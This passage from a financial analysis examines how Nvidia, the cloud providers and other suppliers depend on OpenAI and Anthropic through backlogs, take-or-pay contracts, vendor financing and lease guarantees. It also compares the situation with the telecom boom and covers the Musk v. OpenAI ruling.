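Nvidia also divides its data-centre revenue into two groups, hyperscalers and everyone else. In mid-2026 it moved one company into the hyperscaler group because the company's business model had changed, and it later published recalculated revenue for earlier quarters. The differences between the original and recalculated figures show that this company bought $0.3 billion from Nvidia in the quarter to July 2025, $4.8 billion in the next and $8.4 billion in the one after that. The $8.4 billion was 12 percent of Nvidia's revenue for that quarter.

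Nvidia doesn't name the company. SpaceX is only a guess, but it would fit because it began renting its Colossus computers to Anthropic in the spring of 2026, and because the figures imply purchases of $2.8 billion in the quarter to July 2024, when xAI was fitting out the first Colossus site. Whichever company it is, the figures show that a single buyer can suddenly become important.

A lab that rents its computers can be important to Nvidia without being in either group. Nvidia estimates that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a "meaningful amount" of its revenue in the first half of the fiscal year by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in the same words. Nvidia gives no percentage, and any figure would have to be an estimate because cloud companies can move GPUs between tenants after buying them.

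Nvidia now relies less on hyperscalers than it did a year ago, although some of its other buyers are financially weaker. In the quarter to October 2026, hyperscalers provided $60.1 billion of Nvidia's revenue, while AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises together provided $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The second group's share of data-centre revenue rose from 31 to 44 percent in a year.

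That group includes governments and large industrial companies with good credit. But Nvidia says AI clouds and AI labs currently lack the credit ratings and long-term contracts they need to finance their growth. It also says hyperscalers rent from AI clouds, so some sales to the second group depend on demand from hyperscalers.

### Backlog and who owes it

A company's backlog covers a longer period than its quarterly sales. The accounting measure of backlog, remaining performance obligations, is contracted revenue that the company hasn't yet earned. It generally leaves out any part of a contract that the customer can cancel without a substantial penalty. Some companies also publish their own broader measure, which can include sums they merely expect to receive under signed contracts.

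The table compares companies' backlogs with contracts that they or their customers have announced or the press has reported. The shares are rough because the dates differ and suppliers have already delivered part of some contracts.

| Supplier | Backlog | Date | Part from OpenAI or Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $678 billion | Mid-2026 | OpenAI, perhaps a third |
| Amazon's cloud business | About $578 billion | September 2026 | OpenAI up to 24%, Anthropic at least 19% |
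| Oracle | $553 billion | February 2026 | OpenAI, a little over half |
| Google's cloud business | About $460 billion | March 2026 | Anthropic, 26% to 43% |
| Broadcom, AI products | $73 billion | December 2025 | Anthropic, 29% |
| CoreWeave | $67 billion | December 2025 | OpenAI, up to a third |
| Cerebras | $25 billion | December 2025 | OpenAI, most of it |
| Nebius | Up to $47 billion in announced contracts | March 2026 | None known; Microsoft and Meta are the buyers |

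The four largest backlogs total about $2.3 trillion. OpenAI owes roughly 29 percent of that and Anthropic at least 12 percent, so two unprofitable companies account for around two-fifths of it.

OpenAI's share of Microsoft's backlog has been falling. In January 2026, Microsoft said about 45 percent of its $625 billion backlog came from OpenAI. Oracle is more exposed, because its contract with OpenAI is reportedly worth $300 billion over about five years. That averages about $60 billion a year, and Oracle had forecast revenue of $67 billion for its 2026 fiscal year.

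Google's range is wide because people have counted Anthropic's commitment in different ways. Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026) put the reported value at $200 billion over five years, which would be 43 percent of the backlog. The minimum in Anthropic's prospectus is $121.3 billion, or 26 percent. Anthropic expects to buy another $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU computing from Google between 2028 and 2031, but leaves this out of its table of obligations.

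Adding up backlogs can count the same demand twice. Suppose OpenAI agrees to pay Microsoft $10 billion for computing, and Microsoft rents the machines from CoreWeave for $8 billion. The two companies' combined backlog rises by $18 billion, though OpenAI has committed only $10 billion. Microsoft provided about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. If Microsoft used some of the capacity it rented from CoreWeave to serve OpenAI, CoreWeave depends more on OpenAI than the table shows.

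Revenue from a backlog also depends on the supplier meeting its contract. A cloud company earns nothing from a data centre that has no power or chips, and the customer may be allowed to end the contract if the delay is too long.

### What Anthropic has to pay

More is known about Anthropic's contracts than about most because it had to describe them before selling shares to the public. Its filing of 10 November 2026 lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, some of which run to 2045 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026)). Anthropic owes at least $276.2 billion of this to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses what it has ordered, according to the version filed eight days earlier (Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026)).

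| Supplier | Amount | Period | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays the difference, and can leave only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract and fails to put it right |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can leave if Microsoft breaks the contract, and can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
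| SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month | To May 2029 | Either side can leave with 90 days' notice |

Contracts like the first three are take-or-pay. If a lab commits to spending at least $10 billion but uses only $7 billion of computing, it still pays the full $10 billion. It pays the last $3 billion in a final settlement called a true-up, so each unit of computing it used costs 43 percent more than planned. The lab therefore has a strong reason to find some use for the spare capacity, even one that earns little.

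Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is worth nearly $45 billion over three years at the full monthly rate, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). But either company can exit in 90 days, so SpaceX can count on only about $3.75 billion at any time. Anthropic can't count on the machines for longer than that either, because SpaceX, the parent company of a competitor, could take them back.

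The right to cancel undelivered capacity may also matter in practice. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving late. If a delay affected machines meant for Anthropic, part of the $44.9 billion would no longer be certain.

Anthropic can afford the early payments. It owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, and at the end of that month it had $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, before any money from its flotation. In its filing, Anthropic projects $451.6 billion of costs under these contracts before the end of 2030, so payments after the first 12 months would average about $117 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was running at $68 billion a year, and it spent 58% of that on computing and infrastructure. At that ratio, it would need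 annual revenue of about $200 billion to make the later payments, about three times the third-quarter rate.

Fast growth has made this kind of commitment look cheap so far. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure. A year later it spent 55 percent of its revenue, because revenue had grown faster than the cost of capacity it had already ordered, as Zinner explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). But if revenue fell 20 percent and third-quarter computing costs stayed the same, computing's share of revenue would rise from 58 to 73 percent.

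Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A business that uses Claude through an API can often switch to a rival's model in days, while Anthropic's contract with Amazon lasts ten years. Google, Amazon and Microsoft therefore have firm contracts with a company whose income is not guaranteed.

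Ordering too little computing power is also expensive. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, partly because it needed $5 billion of short-term computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A lab that expects demand to keep growing therefore has good reason to sign long contracts, despite the risk.

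### What OpenAI has promised

The public knows much less about OpenAI's contracts, and most of what it knows comes from suppliers. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. It signed a $38 billion, seven-year contract with Amazon the following month, and in February 2026 the two companies added $100 billion over eight years. These announcements give the total and sometimes the length of a contract, but not the annual minimum or the conditions under which OpenAI could leave.

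CoreWeave has disclosed somewhat more about its contracts, which it describes as generally take-or-pay. Its three agreements with OpenAI are worth a maximum of $22.4 billion in total, whereas the amounts in Anthropic's contracts with its three main clouds are minimums.

OpenAI's longest known commitment is for a campus in Ohio. According to Nvidia's July-quarter filing, OpenAI will lease data centres there for 20 years, with about 4.25 gigawatts for computing equipment. The first of nine buildings should enter service in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year, which begins in early 2028. Nvidia has guaranteed part of the payments, so the landlord doesn't rely on OpenAI's credit alone.

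OpenAI's own totals have varied. In November 2025, Sam Altman, its chief executive, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later, the company reportedly told investors it planned to spend around $600 billion on computing by 2030. The figures cover different periods and may both be accurate, but an investor can't tell from them how much OpenAI would owe if it stopped growing.

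OpenAI's planned spending of $600 billion over five years averages $120 billion a year, three times its annualized third-quarter revenue. For Anthropic, the ratio is about 1.6, based on its contractual obligations through 2030. The comparison is inexact because it sets planned spending against contracts, and because the labs count revenue from partners differently. Still, OpenAI's suppliers seem to be relying on faster growth than Anthropic's suppliers are, and OpenAI has publicly disclosed less about what it owes.

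### Following one lab's money to a chipmaker

Much of a chipmaker's revenue can depend on a lab that appears to be a modest customer. Suppose a chipmaker sells $100 billion of accelerators a year, and a lab buys $10 billion of them itself. The chipmaker then reports a customer that accounts for 10 percent of its revenue.

The lab also rents computers from two cloud providers. Cloud A buys $30 billion worth of accelerators and needs a third of them to serve the lab. Cloud B buys $20 billion worth and needs a quarter of them for the lab.

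| Route | Chipmaker's sales | Share needed for the lab | Sales that depend on the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct purchases | $10 billion | 100% | $10 billion |
| Through cloud A | $30 billion | 33% | $10 billion |
| Through cloud B | $20 billion | 25% | $5 billion |
| Other customers | $40 billion | 0% | $0 |
| Total | $100 billion | | $25 billion |

The lab's true share is 25 percent. In general, if d is the lab's direct share of the chipmaker's revenue, cᵢ is the share bought by cloud i, and fᵢ is the fraction of those purchases that the cloud makes for the lab, then

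total exposure = d + c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … = 0.10 + 0.30 × ⅓ + 0.20 × ¼ = 0.25

If the lab had bought slightly less itself, say $9 billion, the chipmaker wouldn't have had to report it. If cloud A bought its accelerators through a server maker, the chipmaker would report the server maker as its largest customer, and cloud A and the lab might not appear.

Clouds also rent from each other. Suppose cloud B rents 30 percent of its new machines to cloud A, and A uses a third of those for the lab. This adds 0.20 × 0.30 × ⅓, or 2 percentage points, and brings the total to 27 percent. To calculate this, an analyst would need to know how the clouds use their machines, but clouds rarely publish that information.

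An estimate of how much a cloud company's accelerator orders depend on an AI lab has to use the share of new accelerators bought to serve that lab. A lab may provide only a tenth of the company's revenue, most of which comes from older products, but account for half of its new accelerators. Dividing OpenAI's payments by Microsoft's total revenue, which includes Windows and Office, would understate how much Microsoft's accelerator orders depend on OpenAI.

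A chipmaker can also lose sales when a lab stops expanding, even if the lab doesn't fail. Suppose a lab increases its use from 100,000 accelerators to 150,000 in one year and then stays there. Its cloud supplier buys 50,000 new ones in the first year and almost none in the second, apart from replacements. The lab still pays its full rent, so the cloud supplier earns the revenue it expected, but the chipmaker loses nearly all of that business.

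### If a lab stopped paying

Some investors fear that the failure of one lab would ruin its suppliers. A large unpaid contract would ruin a supplier only if the lab provided a large part of its income, the supplier had spent or promised money it couldn't get back, the contract didn't protect it, and no other customer was ready to take the capacity in time at a good enough price.

Suppliers differ greatly in how much their income depends on OpenAI. If OpenAI's part of Microsoft's backlog were spread over six years, it would come to around $38 billion a year, about a tenth of Microsoft's revenue. Microsoft could lose all of it and remain very profitable. Oracle's contract with OpenAI averages nearly as much a year as the total revenue Oracle had forecast for one year, and Cerebras has few large contracts besides its one with OpenAI.

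Nvidia would also survive. If it had lost a quarter of its revenue in the three months to October 2026 and saved nothing on costs, it would still have made an operating profit of more than $48 billion. Its commitments to suppliers are more worrying, because it could end up paying for components long after demand for them had fallen. These commitments reached $390 billion in October, up from $279 billion in July, and equal more than three years of product costs at the current rate.

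Cloud companies are less able to absorb the loss of a customer when they have borrowed to build for that customer alone. Oracle and CoreWeave have both borrowed heavily to expand, and they still owe interest if a data centre stands empty.

Take-or-pay terms protect a supplier if a lab wants less computing, but they help much less if the lab can't pay. US bankruptcy law lets a failed company reject a contract that still has years to run. The supplier then becomes one of many creditors with a claim for damages. For a lease on a building, the law caps the landlord's claim for future rent at the greater of one year's rent or 15 percent of the remaining term, up to a maximum of three years. A 20-year lease may therefore be worth much less in a bankruptcy than the total rent it specifies.

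A common argument is that if a large customer left, others would take the capacity, and the present shortage offers good evidence for this. xAI built Colossus for its own models, and Anthropic now rents computing there. In March 2025, Microsoft reportedly declined an option on about $12 billion of CoreWeave's capacity, and OpenAI signed a contract of nearly the same size. Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term computing also shows that a lab will pay for machines at short notice.

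A new tenant may pay too little to cover a cloud company's fixed costs. Suppose the company receives $10 billion a year from a lab and has fixed costs of $8 billion for debt, leases and power. The lab then fails, and the machines sit idle for a few months before someone else rents them.

| Months empty | New rent, compared with the old | Result in the first year | Result in later years |
|---|---|---|---|
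| 3 | 90% | Loss of $1.3 billion | Profit of $1 billion |
| 6 | 90% | Loss of $3.5 billion | Profit of $1 billion |
| 3 | 60% | Loss of $3.5 billion | Loss of $2 billion |
| 6 | 60% | Loss of $5.0 billion | Loss of $2 billion |

The cloud company loses the same amount in the first year in the second and third cases. In the second, it needs enough cash or credit to last until the new rent comes in. In the third, it loses less time, but the lasting fall in price means it can never cover its costs. A cash reserve can't fix that, so the company has to renegotiate its debt or fail as well.

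Whether the price holds depends mainly on why the lab failed. If OpenAI lost its users to Anthropic and Google, those companies would need more computing power and might take over OpenAI's machines quickly. They could do the same if bad management or a lawsuit brought OpenAI down. But if businesses decided AI wasn't worth its cost, or lenders stopped financing it, the other labs would be trying to reduce their own contracts too.

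The contracts are also so large that a lost customer would be hard to replace. Oracle's agreement with OpenAI averages $60 billion a year, while Anthropic owes all its computing suppliers a combined $70.7 billion over the next 12 months. Replacing OpenAI at Oracle alone would therefore take a new customer almost as large as Anthropic, or many smaller ones. Oracle hasn't built all of this capacity yet, so it could limit its loss by canceling some projects, but the chipmakers would then lose those orders.

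A lost customer is easiest to replace at finished data centres with ordinary Nvidia GPUs, which can run almost any company's models. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips have fewer experienced users, although both companies could use spare machines for their own products. The chip that Broadcom is designing with OpenAI would be hardest to sell to anyone else. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, has described the companies' 10-gigawatt plan as an agreement about direction, with most deliveries between 2027 and 2029, so Broadcom would be left with relatively few unsold chips if OpenAI withdrew now.

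## Suppliers that finance their own customers

Several of the largest AI suppliers provide vendor financing, which means they give their own customers money, credit or guarantees. They own shares in their customers, guarantee their rent or wait months for payment. This lets customers buy more now, but it increases the supplier's losses if a customer later fails. A supplier that was paid on delivery would lose only future sales, while one that financed the customer also has to write off part of what it owns or pay debts it guaranteed.

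### Four forms of financing

The simplest way for a supplier to finance a customer is to buy its shares. The customer can spend the money on the supplier's chips and never has to repay it. If the customer fails, its lenders, landlords and suppliers are paid before its shareholders, who usually get nothing. At the end of July 2026, Nvidia held $99 billion of equity investments and had promised to invest $25 billion more. Over the previous six months it had spent $42.4 billion on shares, or 57 percent of the cash its operations produced, compared with $1.2 billion a year earlier. Some of the shares are in companies that aren't mainly customers, such as Intel. Short-term restrictions on sale covered $36.9 billion of its shares in listed companies, so Nvidia couldn't have sold those quickly.

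A supplier can also guarantee a customer's lease, promising to pay the landlord if the customer doesn't. This costs the supplier nothing at first and lets the landlord borrow more cheaply to build. If the customer defaults, the supplier has to pay the rent and also loses the customer's chip purchases. Google did this too in August 2025, when it agreed to back about $3.2 billion of lease payments that Fluidstack, an AI cloud, owed to the data centre company TeraWulf.

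In mid-2026, Nvidia began promising some AI clouds that it would rent any capacity they couldn't sell. These promises typically last six years and totaled $36 billion in July. The clouds buy Nvidia's equipment and can take capacity back from Nvidia whenever another customer offers more. Nvidia's commitment falls as other customers use the machines, and Nvidia may receive a share of what those customers pay. An earlier deal with CoreWeave, signed in September 2025 and initially worth $6.3 billion, also obliged Nvidia to buy unsold capacity.

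Under such a promise, Nvidia mostly rents the machines that nobody else wants at the price. In a slump, many AI clouds would have unsold capacity at once, so Nvidia's rental bill would rise just as its chip sales fell. It could use some of the machines for its own research, but it already rents computers for that purpose. Those contracts grew from $12.6 billion to $26.0 billion in the three months to October 2025, according to company figures published by Boardroom Alpha, and stood at $29 billion in July 2026.

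The last form of financing is giving a customer longer to pay. A customer that buys $10 billion of chips a quarter and pays after 30 days owes about $3.3 billion at any time. With a year to pay, it would owe $40 billion. If the customer failed, the supplier would have to compete with other creditors for money it had already counted as revenue.

Nvidia usually expects payment shortly after delivery but gives some customers with investment-grade credit ratings 90 days to a year to pay. The amount customers owed it rose from $38.5 billion to $63.1 billion in the six months to July, and five customers owed 70 percent of the July total. The investor Tunguz (2026) calculates in *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter* that the average wait for payment rose from 45 to 60 days in one quarter, after staying between 43 and 46 days for two years. At July's level of sales, the extra 15 days amount to about $16 billion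 of credit.

Tunguz takes this as an early sign that buyers with weaker finances need credit from Nvidia. But Nvidia says the longer terms went to investment-grade customers, which can most easily borrow elsewhere. So the increase is better evidence that Nvidia wanted to spread large orders over several quarters than that its customers were short of money.

| Nvidia's exposure | Amount, July 2026 | When it could lose money | What reduces the exposure |
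|---|---|---|---|
| Shares it owns | $99 billion | Whenever their value falls | Selling them, once restrictions end |
| Shares it has promised to buy | $25 billion | After buying them; $18 billion is due by January 2027 | Failure to meet the conditions for the investment |
| Promises to rent unused capacity | $36 billion | From February 2027 | Other customers using the capacity |
| Leases it signed and plans to pass on | $20 billion | When they start, between early 2027 and early 2029 | Finding other tenants |
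| Guarantees for AI clouds' leases | $3.5 billion | Now | Rent payments over five to seven years; $0.7 billion held in escrow |
| Guarantees for OpenAI's leases in Ohio | Up to $105 billion | From 2028 at the earliest | Rent payments, or a satisfactory credit rating for OpenAI |
| Unpaid customer bills | $63 billion | Now | Payment, normally within a year |

Adding these amounts would be misleading because the $99 billion is the present value of something Nvidia owns, while the $105 billion is the upper limit on payments it may never have to make.

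### The Ohio guarantees

OpenAI will lease its campus in Pike County, Ohio, from SB Energy, a developer backed by SoftBank. Nvidia agreed in August 2026 to guarantee defined parts of the rent and power payments. Nvidia owes nothing yet, because each guarantee generally takes effect only when a building is ready for service and OpenAI's lease on it begins, which isn't expected before early 2028. After that, Nvidia has to pay only if OpenAI defaults in certain ways.

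Each guarantee shrinks over the 20 years of the lease. Suppose the $105 billion covers nine equal buildings, one building opens every six months, and each guarantee falls evenly to zero. When the ninth building opened, the guarantees would total about $94 billion, because the earlier ones would already have shrunk. Ten years later, they would total $42 billion. All the guarantees could end much sooner if OpenAI obtained a satisfactory credit rating.

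US bankruptcy law limits what a landlord can claim from a bankrupt tenant, but that limit generally doesn't protect a guarantor. If OpenAI, the tenant, went bankrupt, SB Energy could therefore recover more from Nvidia, the guarantor, than from OpenAI, which makes the guarantee valuable to the buildings' lenders. In return for the guarantee, the campus may use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions. This keeps rival accelerators, including the one OpenAI is designing with Broadcom, out of most of a 4.25-gigawatt site. Nvidia also has an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts there.

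By 25 October, the most Nvidia could owe under all its guarantees had risen from $108.5 billion to $118 billion, but it had paid nothing under them, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The maximum for guarantees connected with OpenAI was still $105 billion, so the maximum for the others had grown from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion in three months. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said Nvidia would stay selective about future financing, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026).

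Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers reached $540 billion in October, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). The July filing listed $422 billion, excluding guarantees. If the two totals are comparable, orders for components and manufacturing account for all but about $7 billion of the $118 billion increase, and promises to customers grew slowly.

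### What cloud companies own in the labs

Amazon, Google and Microsoft own larger shares of the labs than Nvidia does, and also sell directly to the labs. Amazon and Google together own 28 percent of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI.

These stakes have added a great deal to reported profits. Amazon booked pre-tax gains on Anthropic of $9.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $16.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Google's parent, Alphabet, reported $10.7 billion of net gains on equity securities in the third quarter of 2025, and press reports attributed much of it to Anthropic. Neither company had to sell shares to record these gains, because when new investors pay more for a lab's shares, earlier investors generally raise the value of their own and record the increase as profit.

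Microsoft uses a different method because it has more influence over OpenAI. It records a share of OpenAI's losses as its own, which reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025. In the next quarter, a one-off gain from OpenAI's restructuring added $7.6 billion to Microsoft's net income.

Nvidia recorded $23.7 billion of gains on its shareholdings in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year, equal to 17 percent of its pre-tax profit. Most of these gains were unrealized, so a fall in share prices could reverse them. Gains were much smaller in the October quarter, when Nvidia had operating income of $77.5 billion and net income of $65.3 billion. If it paid tax at the same rate as in the first half, its interest and investment gains for the quarter together came to less than $1 billion.

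Anthropic's flotation gives its shares a daily market price. Each $100 billion fall in its market value would cut the value of Amazon's stake by $14.6 billion, more than the average of $11 billion a year that Anthropic has to spend at Amazon. If Anthropic got into trouble, Amazon's reported profit could therefore suffer well before Anthropic missed a payment.

### One customer's default

Suppose an AI cloud buys $10 billion of accelerators a year from a chipmaker with a gross margin of 75 percent. The cloud then fails, and no other buyer replaces it for a year. If the cloud always paid on delivery, the chipmaker loses $7.5 billion of gross profit.

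Now suppose the chipmaker also owned $4 billion of the AI cloud's shares, was owed $5 billion in unpaid bills and had guaranteed $6 billion of the cloud's rent. In the months before the failure, it had rented $1 billion of unused capacity. It recovers 40 percent of the bills, finds tenants for half of the guaranteed space and gets use worth half of what it spent on the rented machines.

| Loss | Without financing | With financing |
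|---|---|---|
| Gross profit on a year's orders | $7.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Shares | $0 | $4.0 billion |
| Unpaid bills | $0 | $3.0 billion |
| Guaranteed rent | $0 | $3.0 billion |
| Unused capacity | $0 | $0.5 billion |
| Total | $7.5 billion | $18.0 billion |

Financing makes the AI cloud's failure more than twice as costly for the chipmaker, but it may still have been a good decision. Suppose the AI cloud bought accelerators for three years and could not have bought any without the financing. The chipmaker then earned $22.5 billion in extra gross profit and lost $10.5 billion on the financing. It needed $14 billion of extra sales to cover that loss, while a supplier with a 40 percent gross margin would have needed about $26 billion. Nvidia's high margins therefore let it take risks on its customers that most manufacturers could not afford.

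This calculation assumes that the chipmaker couldn't have sold the same accelerators to anyone else. During a shortage it often could have, and then the financing brings in little extra profit to offset the losses.

### Do these deals inflate demand?

Critics call the deals circular because money leaves a supplier as an investment and returns as revenue. In November 2025, Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets* (2025) quoted the analyst Daniel Newman asking, "Is this demand real?" The charge that it isn't depends on four claims:

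1. Suppliers give their customers money or credit.
2. The customers spend it on the suppliers' products.
3. They would have bought less without it.
4. Their own users won't pay enough to cover the cost.

Nobody disputes the first claim. The second is partly true, but the suppliers' money covers only some of the purchases. In a deal that Fortune cited as an example, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud. Even the full $15 billion would cover only half of that contract.

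A similar calculation gives an upper limit for Nvidia. The $42.4 billion it spent on shares in the first half of its fiscal year equaled 24 percent of its revenue. The part that came back as chip sales must have been smaller, since Nvidia also invested in companies that buy few of its accelerators, and labs spend money on staff and other suppliers. But the percentage leaves out guarantees and rental promises, which can also lead to sales without Nvidia paying any cash at the time.

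Nvidia largely accepts the third claim. It expects its rental promises to let AI clouds deploy "incremental" equipment, meaning more than they otherwise would. But while chips are scarce, financing mainly changes who gets them, because other customers would have bought most of them anyway. The greater danger is that Nvidia counts orders from financed customers when deciding how much to commit to its own suppliers, and that those orders disappear once the shortage ends.

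The fourth claim matters most because, if users pay enough, vendor financing has only brought forward purchases that make sense. Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic is growing fast, but both still lose money. Present evidence suggests that demand is real at today's prices, but it doesn't establish that users will pay enough to support 20-year leases.

Nvidia defends this financing by saying that AI clouds and labs have real orders but lack the credit ratings and long contracts that lenders want. A chipmaker may also be better placed than a bank to judge a data centre project, since it knows who is looking for accelerators and could use spare machines itself. The Ohio guarantees partly fit this defence because they end if OpenAI becomes creditworthy enough. But they can run for 20 years, which is a long time for temporary support. OpenAI also raised $122 billion from investors in 2026, so it can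 raise money but lacks cheap long-term credit, and lenders may have good reasons for withholding that.

Outside lenders could help to show whether customers' orders are sound. In August 2026, Nvidia signed preliminary agreements with several large capital providers to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure over time. The providers would judge the risks themselves, so if they lend on a large scale without Nvidia's support, that will be good evidence that the orders are sound. The evidence will be weaker if Nvidia uses its option to guarantee part of the equipment's future value.

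US regulators have also begun looking into Nvidia's accounting. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*, the inquiry is at an early stage and press reports haven't established its focus. It therefore isn't evidence for or against the financing deals.

### The comparison with telecom equipment makers

The usual precedent is the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when network equipment makers lent money to young telephone and internet companies, which used it to buy the lenders' products. Lucent, the largest American maker, had committed about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees to customers by late 2000, roughly a quarter of its annual revenue.

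In 1998, Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to one of these customers, the wireless broadband company Winstar, which went bankrupt in April 2001. A US bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it did not yet need so that Lucent could report higher revenue, and ordered Lucent to repay $188 million plus interest.

Nvidia's financing isn't small compared with Lucent's. Its shareholdings alone equaled about a third of its revenue in the 12 months to July 2026, although that includes gains in their value and stakes in companies that aren't customers. Nvidia also has a weaker claim on its customers' assets, because Lucent was a lender and could demand repayment, whereas shareholders are paid last if a company fails. But shares have no repayment date, so a struggling customer can't default on them as it could on a loan.

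The clearest difference from the telecom boom is in how much of the capacity gets used. Much of the fibre that telecom companies laid went unused for years, whereas AI labs are paying extra for computing power at short notice. Nvidia is also much richer than Lucent was. Its operations produced $74.4 billion of cash in six months, while Lucent needed an emergency bank credit line of $6.5 billion in early 2001. More than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue comes from hyperscalers, which mostly have large profits from other businesses.

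The AI boom is more dangerous than the fibre boom in one respect, because accelerators lose much of their value within about five years. Fibre lasts for decades, so companies that bought it cheaply after the crash could still make good use of it. If demand for AI computing paused for two or three years and then recovered, the owner of an idle data centre would have lost much of what its equipment was worth.

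### The Bank of England's warning

In its Financial Stability Report of late November 2026, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this made stress in one area more likely to spread. According to the Bank, the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026 (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, November 2026). The Bank judged that share prices were still "stretched" on some measures after recent falls, and that they depended on AI delivering the profits investors expect.

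Nvidia's accounts give some support to each of the Bank's three adjectives. Nvidia can sell to a company, rent from it and own shares in it, and the resulting risks appear in different notes to the accounts, under different rules. Most of the possible cost doesn't appear on the balance sheet until a guarantee takes effect or a customer defaults. An investor who looked only at Nvidia's $33 billion of debt would therefore underestimate how much it could lose if its customers got into trouble.

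## Court rulings and government orders

A court or a government can disrupt these contracts even when every company involved can pay. In 2026, Elon Musk asked a court to undo OpenAI's corporate structure, the US Defense Department told its contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic, and the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

A court ruling or government order can be a single point of failure. It may take effect on the day an official signs it, and stockpiled chips offer no protection. It can also affect all of a company's contracts at once. A lab that rents from five clouds can cope if one of them fails, but not if a government bans the lab itself. Nor can a company seek legal permission elsewhere, since an exporter that needs a US licence can get one only from the US government. The closest equivalent to a reserve is extra time, through either a phase-out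 period or a stay, which suspends a ruling during an appeal.

| Effect of the decision | Example | Who loses first | What limits the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undoes a company's structure | The remedies Musk sought against OpenAI | Investors and lenders | A stay, or compensation instead of a break-up |
| Stops a product | The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models | The lab and its users | Older models that remain on sale |
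| Closes a market | The 2025 licence rule for Nvidia's H20 chip | A chipmaker with stock made for that market | Demand elsewhere |
| Raises a cost | Tariffs and patent damages | Importers and manufacturers | High profit margins |

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. A year later OpenAI set up a subsidiary in which investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and Microsoft eventually invested more than $13 billion (Murray and Andhov, 2026, *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*). In October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The OpenAI Foundation received 26 percent of it, slightly less than Microsoft.

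Musk had sued in 2024, claiming that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had breached a charitable trust (a duty to use donated money for its stated purpose) and enriched themselves unjustly, and that Microsoft had helped them. OpenAI replied that Musk had attached no conditions to his gifts and that it needed a commercial structure to compete with Google DeepMind. It also said Musk had been willing to accept such a structure if he was in charge.

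Elon Musk's lawyers asked the court to make the defendants give up as much as $134 billion, remove Altman and Brockman, and reverse OpenAI's 2025 restructuring (Tolomia, 2026, *Sam Altman beat Elon Musk in the AI world’s biggest courtroom battle*). Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026) gives a figure of up to $150 billion. The money would have gone to OpenAI's foundation, not to Musk.

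The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. On 18 May, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and immediately dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). The jurors answered only the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The court therefore didn't decide whether OpenAI's leaders had breached a trust.

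Musk dismissed the result as a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026)). He is unlikely to win, because the date by which he should have known of the alleged breach is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact. The judge made much the same point after the verdict, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). A successful appeal would probably lead to another trial, so any remedy is likely to be years away.

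### What a different verdict would have forced

A verdict for Musk would not have changed anything that day. The judge could have rejected it, she was still hearing arguments about remedies, and OpenAI would certainly have asked for a stay. The effect on OpenAI's partners would have depended on which remedy she chose.

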